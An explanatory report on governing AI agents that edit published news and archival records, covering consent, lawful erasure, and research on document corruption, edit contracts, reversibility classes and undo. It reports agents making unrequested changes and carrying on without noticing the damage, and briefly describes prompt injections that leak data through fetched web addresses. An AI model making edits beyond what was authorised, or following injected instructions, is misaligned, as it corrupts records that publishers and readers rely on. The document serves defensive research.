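On a hosted site, the platform runs the servers, the publisher controls the account, and the author wrote the words. The platform can change a work, but that gives it no competence over the content. It is less clear whether that competence belongs to the publisher or the author. InterPARES defines a record's author as the person with the authority and capacity to issue it, or the person in whose name it was issued. Both the newspaper and the reporter could count as the author of a bylined article, because the newspaper issues it and the reporter's name is on it.

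Copyright law protects authors separately. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets them object to a distortion, mutilation or other modification of their work that would harm their honour or reputation. They keep this moral right of integrity even after selling the copyright. Countries apply it differently. British law excludes work made for reporting current events and most writing made for newspapers, so a staff reporter on a British paper could not use it to stop Adler's project. US federal law gives a comparable right only for certain works of visual art. A French film-maker might well use the right against a platform whose agent recut a video.

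The law sets a minimum, but a work's value as evidence also depends on the author's consent when a change affects words that readers will attribute to the author. A reasonable rule would require the publisher's approval for every change, and the author's approval too for any new wording under the author's name. The platform's consent alone would never be enough. If nobody can trace the author, the agent should only add notes that are clearly the publisher's.

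Suppose a freelance columnist deliberately wrote "Elisabeth Cole" in a piece about the councillor's early career. Changing the name to Marsh would spoil the column and make its author look careless. Adding an index entry instead would leave the column unchanged and need only the newspaper's approval.

### The cost of approval and the need to correct

Requiring approval could make the agent pointless. If Adler spent 30 seconds on each of the 40,000 articles, she would need 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. She would probably stop reading carefully long before the end.

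She can save most of that time by approving a list instead. The agent first prepares every change as a draft, which the table allows. Suppose 38,500 articles need only a link note, and each document at a new address has the same title and publisher as the old one. Adler checks a random sample of 300, which takes two and a half hours. If she finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the notes are wrong, which could still be up to 385 notes. To lower that limit to 0.1%, she would have to check about 3,000, which would take 25 hours.

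Sampling is a poor way to catch rare but serious mistakes, so Adler looks individually at the other 1,500 articles, 600 with no clear replacement for a link and 900 that mention someone who might be Marsh. She spends two minutes on each, or 50 hours in total. The whole job takes her between 52 and 75 hours, depending on the sample. Wikipedia's editors likewise approve a bot's task instead of each of its edits.

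Publishers also have good reasons to correct old articles, and slow approval can leave a harmful error online. The European Court of Human Rights' *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023) describes two kinds of addition that Belgian news publishers already use, a rectification for inaccurate information and an "electronic communication" for incomplete information. Both can leave the original text visible. For urgent cases such as the wrong dose, the newspaper could approve a standard warning in advance and let the agent attach it while an editor prepares the new version. This would still count as approval under the table's rules, provided the editor had already set the warning's wording and the conditions for using it.

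### Lawful erasure against preservation

Sometimes adding a note is not enough, because the harm comes from the original words. *Hurbain* concerned a 1994 article in the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* that named a doctor, G., who, while under the influence of alcohol, had caused a crash that killed two people. G. received a suspended sentence in 2000 and obtained legal rehabilitation in 2006. In 2008 *Le Soir* put its archive online, and a search for G.'s name then brought up the article. Belgian courts ordered the publisher to replace the name with X.

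The European Court of Human Rights upheld the order in 2023 by twelve votes to five. It agreed that press archives should generally remain "authentic, reliable and complete", and limited alterations to what is strictly necessary. But it accepted the Belgian court's view that an added note would let the stigma persist indefinitely. Voorhoof (2023) points out in *European Court of Human Rights (Grand Chamber): Hurbain v. Belgium* that the court had never before upheld a change to lawfully published journalism in an online archive. The five dissenting judges considered removal from search results a less restrictive remedy.

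The judgment is relevant to Adler's name index. Suppose another Elizabeth Marsh, a nurse, appears in a 2003 report of a driving conviction. An agent that filed the report under the councillor's name would defame the councillor. If it gave the nurse her own entry, it would make her old conviction easier to find, which is the harm G. complained of. These risks are the main reason index entries about people need individual approval.

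It also gives a reason not to let agents anonymise articles on their own initiative. According to the court, publishers have to weigh privacy against the archive only when the person concerned expressly requests it, and that person must substantiate the harm. If the nurse made such a request, an editor or lawyer would decide, and a person would make the change as an exception to the table.

An unalterable history makes this harder, because the log's before-and-after field would preserve the nurse's name next to the words that replaced it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, addresses this with a log that encrypts sensitive content and chains its entries together with hashes that do not cover the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted and logs the redaction. The content is then unrecoverable,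 but an auditor can still verify that every decision took place.

The design does keep a hash of the content. If the content is as short as a name, anyone who guessed the name could confirm it by hashing the guess and comparing the two hashes. A newspaper could prevent this by adding a secret random value to the name before hashing it, then deleting that value when it erases the name.

Erasure also limits the duty to undo, because nobody should be able to restore the name to the public page. The court in *Hurbain* did not settle whether the newspaper may keep the original in its authoritative store. The first Belgian order covered every database under the publisher's responsibility, and *Le Soir* had anonymised its internal master copy as well, but the court ruled only on the public version. It gave weight to the fact that anyone interested could still consult the print edition. A newspaper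 that exists only online has no such copy, so a restricted original would have to serve instead. If an order covers the authoritative record, the newspaper has to comply and should then document that its copy is incomplete, as B.2.d requires of a preserver.

### How the University of Virginia protocol compares

*The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* (Lo, 2026) starts from similar concerns about control and reversibility, but it mainly governs which AI systems may read archival collections or train on them. Its core rule denies access to irreversible models unless they can show which items they drew on and the archive keeps an enforceable right to stop further use. By default, the protocol permits retrieval systems, which search a collection when someone asks a question and leave the source material under the archive's control. It blocks the training of general-purpose commercial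 models.

Lo borrows a principle of reversibility from conservators, under which archivists avoid doing what they cannot undo. In the protocol, this means being able to stop using a model. But an archive that shuts down an editing agent can still be left with 40,000 altered articles, because shutting it down does not undo its edits.

Suppose a university archive held the newspaper's digitised articles and ran Adler's agent on its own servers. *UVA Archival AI Protocol Implementation Toolkit* (Lo, 2026) gives reviewers four conditions for approving a project that involves no training. The archive must be able to remove its data and shut down the system, outputs must link back to the original items, the project must serve a purpose such as discovery or research, and staff must handle sensitive material under existing policies. Adler's project could meet all four conditions even if the agent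 overwrote every article, as long as each new text linked to its source item.

The logs have the same gap. The protocol's minimum log for each interaction covers the time, the system and its version, the type of user, the query, the items retrieved, the citations and the output. An archivist could find the agent's new text there, but not the old text, the person who approved the change or a way to reverse it. The toolkit's separate decision log records a reviewer and conditions for the project as a whole, which helps identify who gave the agent its authority.

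The toolkit and the table agree on descriptions. When an AI system describes material that the archive has barely catalogued, Lo treats the result as a draft, labels it as AI-generated and requires an archivist to review it before release. The toolkit is stricter about consent. A donor can choose a clause that forbids any AI training or "related computational process" without prior written permission, and that wording could well cover an editing agent. For collections from Indigenous communities, reviewers must consider the community as well as the donor, because the community has its own right to determine how others use its knowledge. An archive should apply the same check before an agent rewrites a description of such material.

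Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101* (2026) objects to the protocol's emphasis on institutional control. It argues that libraries and archives exist to provide access and should not decide in advance what readers may do with the material. It also argues that the core rule amounts to a blanket ban on training, because no current technology can trace a model's output to the particular items it was trained on. This is a serious objection to limits on reading, but it does not apply to limits on writing. Readers lose nothing when an agent cannot overwrite the catalogue, and open access is more valuable when the material is authentic.

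The university's extensions to the protocol have so far concerned AI training. The University of Virginia Library's *Statement of Shared Practice and UVA Archival AI Protocol* invites institutions to endorse six voluntary commitments and gives signatories an anonymised ledger of the AI training requests that others receive. But the University of Virginia (2026) describes the protocol as a living document, and a later version could add the missing rules on who may edit records, what the log must keep and how staff reverse a change.

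## Experiments on what language models do to documents they edit

Approval lists and separate accounts control which changes an agent may attempt, but an agent can still make mistakes in a permitted change. For example, it may drop an entry or alter a date while reordering a catalogue. Researchers have measured this accidental damage, mostly in office files and plain-text documents. The results depend heavily on how much of the document the model has to rewrite.

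### How DELEGATE-52 tests an editor

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduced DELEGATE-52, a set of 310 work environments in 52 professional fields, including Python programming, accounting, genealogy and music notation. Each environment contains a real document from the web, 5 to 10 editing tasks, and related files that the model doesn't need. The documents are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) long, or very roughly 1,500 to 4,000 English words.

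Researchers normally check an edited document against a correct version, but experts would take a long time to write one for every task. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing each editing instruction with another that reverses it. A model that carries out both without error ends up with the original document, so the original serves as the correct version.

One environment uses the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The forward instruction tells the model to split the ledger into files, one for each expense category. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them into a single ledger in date order. If the model copied a payment of $84.50 as $48.50 while splitting the ledger, the merged ledger would have every entry in the right place but one wrong amount. The next round trip, which might convert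 the amounts to euros and back, would start from that faulty ledger.

After each round trip, a program compares the current document with the original and calculates a reconstruction score. To do this, it breaks both documents into parts, using rules written for the document's field. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score sharply, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms has no effect. The score measures how much of the content matches, with weights that the researchers chose for each field, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that one word in five is wrong.

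Each run consisted of ten round trips, or 20 separate edits. Laban and colleagues tested 19 models.

### Scores after 20 edits

The table shows average scores for six of the models. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the document's score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
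| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten, so a short trial is a poor predictor of how an agent will do on a long project. When Laban and colleagues extended the runs to 100 edits, GPT 5.4's score fell below 60% and was still declining.

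Python was the only one of the 52 fields in which most models finished with a score of at least 98%, the level at which the researchers consider a model ready for delegated work. Seventeen of the 19 models reached that level in Python, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in only 11 fields. Models generally did better on code and highly structured files than on prose such as recipes and fiction. This is probably partly because developers can check code automatically during training but have few such checks for prose. News articles and catalogue notes are more like the prose than the code.

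Models did more damage to longer documents. GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Irrelevant files also did harm that built up slowly. Removing them barely changed GPT 5.4's score after one round trip but raised its final score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

In the main experiment, the model had to write out in full every file it changed. Laban and colleagues then gave four GPT models a basic harness, the software that runs a model's session and connects it to tools. The models could now read files, write files and run code, so in principle they could have changed only the necessary lines. They scored about 6 points lower on average than without the harness, and GPT 5.4 finished at 68.3%. The models still wrote out many files in full, and the tool calls gave them two to five times as much text to read.

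Models did far worse with images than with text. In a small trial with six image-editing environments, none of the nine models had a final score above 31%, so an agent that retouches archive photographs is probably a greater risk than one that edits captions.

### Why reviewers miss sparse errors

In individual runs, a model typically returned the document almost intact for several round trips and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These large drops accounted for about 80% of all the damage, although the averages suggest a steady decline. Stronger models had fewer large drops and had them later.

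Suppose an agent edits 100 catalogue files, each containing 100 facts, and gets 1% of the facts wrong. If it makes one mistake in every file, a reviewer who carefully checks any single file will find a problem. If all the mistakes are in one file, a reviewer who checks ten files at random has a 90% chance of finding none. In the second case, the reviewer will probably approve the batch, and may check fewer files next time because the agent seems reliable.

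A ruined file is easy to recognise if someone opens it, and a program can check every file for obvious signs of damage. Counting the entries before and after an edit, for example, will usually reveal a deletion. But deletions came mainly from the weaker models. The leading models more often corrupted an entry without removing it, so the count would still match. In the ledger, checking the total would expose the $48.50 payment, but no count or total would show that the model had swapped the names of two payees.

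A second model could read everything, but Laban and colleagues found this unreliable too. They asked GPT 5.4 to rate how similar pairs of documents were, and compared its ratings with the scores from their field-by-field programs. For documents of similar length, the ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores. GPT 5.4 tended to overrate the similarity of documents that looked alike but differed in an important detail, as a published record and a badly edited version of it normally would.

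### Small corrections and newer models

The 25% loss probably overstates the danger of a single correction, such as fixing one date in an old article. Laban and colleagues could only use tasks with an exact reverse, and they deliberately chose ones that transform the document, such as taking a ledger apart and putting it back together. They also found that models had more difficulty reorganising a document than changing it locally. However, models carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six, which can make the change easier to reverse and the score too high.

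Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with a simplified harness. Microsoft, which employs all three researchers, argues that verification loops and specialised tools can reduce the damage in production systems, but it gives no measurements of the reduction.

The models are also old by the standards of December 2026. GPT 5.4 came out in March, and the paper has no scores for its successors, so its results don't show how well current models would preserve a document over 20 edits. The best evidence on newer models comes from tests with shorter tasks.

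*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agent systems on 642 short jobs in Microsoft Word, such as making a word bold or inserting a chart and labelling it. Claude Opus 5 completed 87.1% correctly, while three people who did the same jobs averaged 82.8%. The other seven systems scored between 44.5% and 66.7%. Park and colleagues examined the 59 incorrect documents that Opus 5 produced and attributed only five, fewer than 1% of all the jobs, to a change in the wrong place or one that nobody had requested. But the documents were simple and artificial, and the checks covered only the surrounding content that mattered for each job, so they could have missed other stray changes.

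An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on real documents. For *WordInferBench*, Ding, Park and colleagues (2026) took Word files from the web, reset the formatting of one object in each, and told agents to restore it. In the hardest version of the task, the agent had to work out the right formatting from the rest of the document. Opus 4.6 left everything outside the target intact in 89.6% of these cases. Common stray changes across the systems tested included altered wording, even though the tasks concerned only formatting.

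Some agents also damaged the file. A Word document is a compressed package of smaller files, and these agents unpacked it, edited the code inside and repacked it. Ding and colleagues found that Word sometimes would not open the resulting file or discarded the changes without warning. An archive that accepted such a file without opening it might not discover the problem for years.

### Correct edits that change something else

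Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, designed OfficeEditBench to measure unwanted changes as well as missing ones. In one of its 170 tasks, an analyst wants to correct California's electricity total for January from 20,705,477 to 20,075,477 megawatt-hours. The agent must update a workbook, a chart in a presentation and the conclusions that depend on the figure. It must not change the raw source records or the figures for other states and months. A strict pass requires every necessary change and no forbidden ones.

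Wu and Wu tested three products, WorkBuddy, Doubao and OpenAI's Codex, and froze the results in September 2026. Codex, running GPT-6 Sol in at least some of the tests, made the requested change correctly in all 50 easy tasks but passed only 42 of them. In each of the eight failures, a hidden worksheet had become visible. That may be harmless in an office spreadsheet, but a hidden sheet in a published dataset could contain names the publisher meant to withhold.

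The same thing happened in the 70 tasks of medium difficulty. Codex got full marks for the requested changes in 49 of them but still failed five of those, and WorkBuddy got full marks in 45 but failed eight of those. Some of the other mistakes would be easy to overlook. In one task, WorkBuddy reportedly replaced a formula for an average with the number it produced, so the cell looked right but would no longer update when the data changed. In another, it changed a payment deadline and left out the condition that the invoice had to be compliant.

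None of the products passed any of the 50 hard tasks, which each involved a linked spreadsheet, presentation and document. Codex returned a full set of readable files for 49 of the tasks, and the checking program reported altered text outside the target in all 49. Codex also averaged only 44 points out of 100 for the changes it was supposed to make, so stray changes were not the only problem. Wu and Wu had not compared the checking program's results with human judgement, and the program may have rejected some acceptable wording. The products also had different opportunities to retry, so the results are a poor basis for ranking them. The easy tasks give the clearest evidence, because Wu and Wu compared the input and output files and confirmed what had changed.

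### Whether better software around the model helps

The harness can make a large difference. In *DocOps*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 210 tasks with spreadsheets, Word files, presentations and PDFs. Their programs checked whether the agent had made the requested changes and preserved specified parts of the file. A human reviewer agreed with the programs on 122 of 128 sampled results.

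GPT-5.5 passed 13.8% of the tasks with a fixed set of document tools, 52.4% in a harness that let it type commands, and 64.8% in Codex, where it could write and run its own programs. Adding written guidance on each file format raised its Codex score to 67.1%, the best result in the experiment. Such guidance lowered the scores of several other models.

In DELEGATE-52, by contrast, tools made models slightly worse. The results may differ because DELEGATE-52 uses plain-text files that a model can write out directly, whereas an Excel workbook contains formulas, links and hidden settings that are hard to change without code. The two harnesses also differed in quality. Neither experiment shows how much a good harness improves preservation alone, because the DocOps pass rate also depends on completing the task.

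Agents still had serious problems even with good harnesses. Averaged across the harnesses it ran in, GPT-5.5 passed 72.5% of single edits but only 23.7% of tasks that drew on several documents. Jiang and colleagues identified three main kinds of failure. One was "destructive editing", in which the agent broke formulas, styles, tables or protected content while making a local change.

In *LEDGER*, Wang, Garg and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce errors by giving the model only the parts of a document that matter to an edit. Their software maps the document as a graph, in which each section, table or figure is a point and lines connect those that cite or depend on each other. When a user requests an edit, the software gives the model the target passage and the parts connected to it. After the edit, the software checks for broken references and inconsistent terms. Across six models, the average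 consistency score was 76.5% with this method, compared with 56.6% when the model received the whole document. The size of the test is unclear because the paper gives a total of 1,900 cases but lists categories that add up to 880.

Consistency is also a risky goal for published records. Wang and colleagues want an edit in one place to reach every passage that depends on it, which makes sense for a draft report. But if a newspaper's agent changed the cost of the swimming pool in one article, software with this aim might suggest also changing the finance director's original estimate in three others. A better use of the graph would be to list the articles that depend on a corrected passage, so that an editor could decide which of them needed a note.

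Simpler precautions may do more to protect the rest of a document. One is to make the agent quote the words it wants to replace. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) compares ways of specifying an edit to computer code when the file has changed since the agent read it. Edits that gave line numbers went to the wrong place without an error message 99% of the time. Edits that quoted the existing text never did so under strict matching, and did so about 2% of the time when the software accepted the first match. A publishing system could apply the same rule to articles and refuse an edit if the quoted text was missing or appeared more than once.

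Another precaution is to limit the size of each change. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system for editing research manuscripts that confines each change to a few lines and accepts it only after automatic checks. In a stress test of 192 repairs with ready-made fixes, the paper's measure of preserved content was 1.00 with these controls and 0.00 without them. When a language model wrote the fixes instead, 84.9% of the changes accepted by the final version of the system fully repaired the fault. The controls were better at protecting the surrounding text than at ensuring a good repair. *RevGuard* (2026) adds a rule that ties permission for each edit to a particular version of the document.

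### Transcribing and repairing historical text

Libraries and newspapers can also use models to transcribe scans and repair old digital files. Mistakes are hard to spot because the original may be faint, damaged or full of irregular spellings. RISE, a research-support group at the University of Basel, tests current models on such material in its Humanities Data Benchmark. The best scores, out of 100, were 99.1 for printed German advertisements in Fraktur (an old Gothic typeface), 91.4 for extracting information from Swiss library cards, and 88.4 for fifteenth-century German manuscripts. RISE converts several different measures to a common scale, so these scores aren't percentages of letters transcribed correctly.

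One of the tasks resembles what an editing agent might do in an archive. The models must correct malformed data files of book advertisements from the *Avisblatt*, an eighteenth-century newspaper. The best score was 98.7, and several other models scored less than a point lower. Models this good could save an archivist a great deal of work, but they could still leave many errors across thousands of advertisements.

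Results also varied between runs of the same model. On company minutes from the 1930s to the 1960s, RISE recorded scores of 92.0 and 25.4 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 within about a week. Different prompts or settings may explain the gap, but an archive that changed either one mid-project could see a similar gap, so it would need to test the new configuration before letting the model continue.

The manuscript task requires models to keep the historical spelling. A single accuracy score counts a misread letter and a modernised spelling as the same error, although they do different harm. A misreading often produces nonsense, which a reader may notice and check against the scan. A modernised word reads naturally, so readers have no reason to check it, and a historian searching for the old form won't find it. An archive can limit both harms by showing the scan beside the transcript.

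## Tests of permission limits and undo

Language models still make mistakes when they edit documents, so publishers need ways to block or reverse bad edits. Researchers have tested both. Jinkun Chen and colleagues at Dalhousie University and Meta developed *RevGuard*, which checks each edit against a set of limits before the edit takes effect. Waghmare and Sufi at Two Much Labs in Singapore developed reversibility classes, which group an agent's actions by how completely someone could undo them.

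### How an edit contract works

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to change the title of a paper. After the agent reads the file, a co-author revises a section of it. The agent then saves its earlier copy with the new title, overwriting the co-author's revision. An automatic check that only confirms the title is correct and the paper converts to a PDF without errors would still pass.

RevGuard guards against this with an edit contract, a set of limits that software enforces on a single edit. Chen and colleagues write it as C = (v, R, W, A, B, P):

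- v is the base version, the exact state of the files when the agent read them.
- R is the set of files that the edit reads.
- W is the set of files that the edit writes.
- A is the set of files that the edit is allowed to touch. Every file in W must also be in A.
- B is the maximum number of lines that the edit may change.
- P is a list of exact pieces of text that must survive, each tied to a particular file.

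In one test task, the agent must change the title "A Baseline Paper" to "A Transaction-Safe Paper" without changing the author or body. W and A each contain one file, main.tex. The published example doesn't list R, but the agent only needs to read that file. B is two lines, enough to delete the old title and add the new one. P contains the author's name, Ada Researcher, and the labels for the introduction and method sections.

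The edit then goes through four steps:

1. **Read.** The agent reads the files, and the software records their version and installs the contract.
2. **Stage.** The agent prepares its edit in a holding area, which leaves the real files unchanged. From this point, it cannot loosen the contract.
3. **Preview.** A program checks the staged edit against the contract. If the edit passes, the program computes an identifier from the base version, the contract and the staged text.
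4. **Commit or roll back.** The software saves the edit only if the identifier still matches and nobody has changed the files. Otherwise the agent must read the files again or discard its edit.

If a co-author revises a section during step 2, the files no longer match v and the software blocks the save. The agent has to start again from the revised paper, so it doesn't overwrite the co-author's work.

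One language model drafts the contract from the user's instruction, a second model can review it, and an ordinary program produces the final version, so the model that edits the document doesn't set its own limits. But none of these models has competence in the archivists' sense, so a newspaper would still need a person to approve the contract or set rules that every contract must follow. For Ruth Adler's link notes, such a rule could put the entire existing article in P.

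### Results with and without contracts

Chen and colleagues planted a fault in each test task, such as the removal of a protected passage, to see whether it would reach the saved document. The main test had 12 tasks, two editing models (GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5), three ways of producing the contract, and two repeats, or 144 runs in total. None of the planted faults reached the saved document, and the agents made the requested edit correctly in 136 runs (94%). Drafting and reviewing a contract cost about one cent per run.

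A larger comparison tested each combination of 30 tasks, three editing models and five methods twice, for 900 runs. The researchers later added 180 runs with Git, the version control system most programmers use, at a reviewer's request.

| Method | Tasks completed | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Replace quoted text | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Replace quoted text, tied to the file's content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
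| Merge with Git | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract from one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract with a second model's review | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Making an agent quote the words it is replacing helps place the edit correctly, but it did little to stop the planted faults. Rewriting the whole file let no faults through, but agents rarely finished the task that way. The value of the second model's review is uncertain. In the main test, it brought seven of 48 contracts closer to what the instruction allowed and made none worse, but it didn't raise the number of completed tasks. In the larger comparison, agents completed fewer tasks with the review than without it.

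The zeros for contracts are less impressive than they look, because many of the planted faults broke the kinds of limits that a contract sets, on files, lines and protected text. A contract doesn't check whether the new text is right. In a later test, an agent was supposed to change a heading but changed the same phrase in a hidden comment instead. The preview accepted the edit because it stayed within two lines and left the protected text alone. Similarly, a contract that let an agent change one line of the swimming pool article would allow it to enter a wrong cost.

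The larger comparison is also formally inconclusive because the researchers had decided in advance that every contract with a second review had to install properly, and one did not. All the tests used small edits to documents in LaTeX, a typesetting language common in science, and the editing models were small and are now old. The researchers had not released their code or data when they wrote the paper, so outsiders could not yet repeat the tests.

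### Why version control is not enough

Git combines two people's changes with a three-way merge, which compares each person's version with the version they both started from. If they changed different lines, Git keeps both changes, and if they changed the same lines differently, it reports a conflict for someone to resolve. A merge without conflicts is called clean.

In the RevGuard comparison, agents reached the merge step in 176 of the 180 Git runs, and every merge was clean, but 123 planted faults ended up in the saved documents. In the 36 runs that tested whether an agent's edit could coexist with a colleague's, agents completed every task and saved no faults. In the other 144 runs, they completed only 17 tasks and saved all 123 faults.

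Git detects conflicting changes but doesn't check whether anyone authorised them. If an agent rewrites a quotation while nobody else is editing the article, there is no conflict to detect. A publisher that relied on version control alone could recover the old quotation, but it would publish the altered one until someone noticed and restored the original. Many organisations add their own rules to Git, such as requiring a colleague's review before a merge, but the experiment tested Git without them.

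Version control also protects only the work that someone has saved to it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, mostly from GitHub. Some reports described actual harm or a demonstrated attack and made clear how much people could recover. Among these, recovery was easy in 31% of cases, for instance with Git, and took substantial effort in 29%. In the other 40%, at least some of the harm was permanent, sometimes because the user hadn't yet saved the work to Git. These figures probably overstate how often damage is permanent, because people are more likely to report disasters than minor mishaps.

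Agents also often missed their own mistakes. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that shows an agent the effects of each command and holds all its changes until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the damage looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject it. This is a good reason for a newspaper to hold an agent's edits for approval, even if its site already has version history.

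### Five classes of reversibility

How far someone can undo an edit depends on what it changed and who has seen the result. Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes on this basis and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The user can put back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
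| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort; this includes changes to access and passwords | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Outsiders have received information, or something is permanently lost | Never act without approval |

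R1 requires exact restoration, which is possible only under three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or agent making the change must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed version. An audit trail that stores the old text can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

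Under the third condition, publication counts as irreversible even when the publisher can delete the page. Suppose an agent publishes a false accusation against a councillor, and an editor deletes it ten minutes later. The deletion stops more people from reading it, but some already have, and one of them may have taken a screenshot or sent it to the councillor's employer.

Under this rule, nearly every change to the text of a live article is R4, because its purpose is to show readers something new. This puts a dated note about a moved link in the same class as a rewritten quotation, which could do far more harm. The classes help a publisher decide when to involve a person, but not which changes that person should refuse. Waghmare and Sufi accept this limit and do not treat reversibility as a substitute for judging severity or authority.

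The boundary between classes is also difficult to draw when a change sends out a notification only as a side effect. Waghmare and Sufi classify such a change by how easily someone can reverse the change itself. But a correction to a catalogue entry could trigger an e-mail to every reader who has saved that entry. Those readers would then know about the correction, so someone could reasonably put it in a higher class.

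### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help classify 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers. They put 333 in R0, the label for tools that neither change anything nor reveal information. Of the other 203, they put 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and more than half, 115, in R4, the irreversible label. An agent's software also labels unknown tools R4 until someone classifies them.

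The protocol already lets developers attach hints to a tool, such as whether it only reads data or may destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes for the 481 tools where they could compare the result with the registry. The translated class differed from the registry's for 118 tools, about a quarter. It was higher for 85 and lower for 33. Ten tools classed as irreversible in the registry had hints marking them as read-only. Hints also cannot express R2, because they don't indicate whether a further step could make up for a change.

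These differences do not show which label is right, because the registry is a draft. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of those ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. This was also a weak test of agreement, because Sufi is a co-author and, for 139 of the tools, he approved in batches ratings that an AI system had proposed. The authors planned a comparison between three people but did not carry it out.

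The disagreement was worst for R1, where a wrong label would do the most damage because the agent may act before telling anyone. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry had placed in R1, and the review moved 30 of them to a higher class. Some of these differences come from assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it, which vary between organisations. A newspaper should therefore test a ready-made R1 label on its own system.

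### Whether the classes reduce approval requests

Classifying actions well could spare people from approving harmless ones while still catching dangerous ones. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded agent runs from two public test suites, AgentDojo and tau-squared-bench. Some of the runs contained prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. The researchers compared where their software would have paused for a person's approval with a simpler rule that requires approval for every action that writes data.

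The researchers could identify the action that did the harm in 29 successful attacks. Their software would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, compared with 18 under the simpler rule. The whole difference comes from how the software treats fetching a web page. It counts this as a possible leak once the agent has read other data, because an agent can hide private information in the address it requests. When the researchers treated fetching a page as ordinary reading, their software would have asked for approval before only 18 of the actions.

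The classes wouldn't have reduced how often people had to give approval. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, there would have been 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule, or about 1.6 per run in both cases. All the recordings came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody interrupted the agents, so the study can't show how the agents or their users would have responded.

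People often approve permission requests without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one request for a clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

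Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approval requests with that automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had little to lose, and an editor whose own newspaper is at risk might be more careful. Still, the decline over a session suggests that a publisher shouldn't expect much protection from the fiftieth approval request of the day. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks, but only 3% of individual requests. Users may reject plans for reasons other than safety, but the gap gives some support to approving a list of edits together, as Adler does.

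A person reviewing one edit at a time can also miss a problem that appears only when edits are combined. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. An agent might ask to shorten a news article's introduction, and an hour later to delete a note further down. Each edit looks harmless, but together they could remove every mention of the newspaper's correction to the story.

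### Restoring a file without erasing later work

Undoing an edit is harder once other people have worked on the same document. Suppose an agent edits the second paragraph of a draft article at noon and gets a name wrong. At two, a colleague adds a court date to the sixth paragraph. At three, the editor notices the wrong name and wants to undo the agent's edit.

Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways to do this:

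- **Restoring the snapshot** replaces the whole file with the copy from before the agent's edit. The right name comes back, but the court date disappears.
- **A conditional restore** first checks whether anyone has changed the file since the agent's edit. Here someone has, so the software leaves the file alone and asks a person to deal with it.
- **A three-way merge** compares the old copy, the agent's version and the current file. It can then take out only the agent's change, which restores the name and keeps the court date.

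The researchers tried each method on four small text files. When a colleague had later edited a different paragraph from the agent, the snapshot erased the colleague's edit every time, while the merge always kept it and removed the agent's. When both edits were on the same line, the snapshot again erased the colleague's edit, and the other two methods left the file for a person to sort out. All three methods worked when nobody had edited the file after the agent, so a simple undo test without a later edit could miss the problem.

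The three-way merge is the same technique that let 123 faults through in the RevGuard comparison. It is good at separating one person's changes from another's, which makes it useful for undo, but it doesn't determine whether a change should be made.

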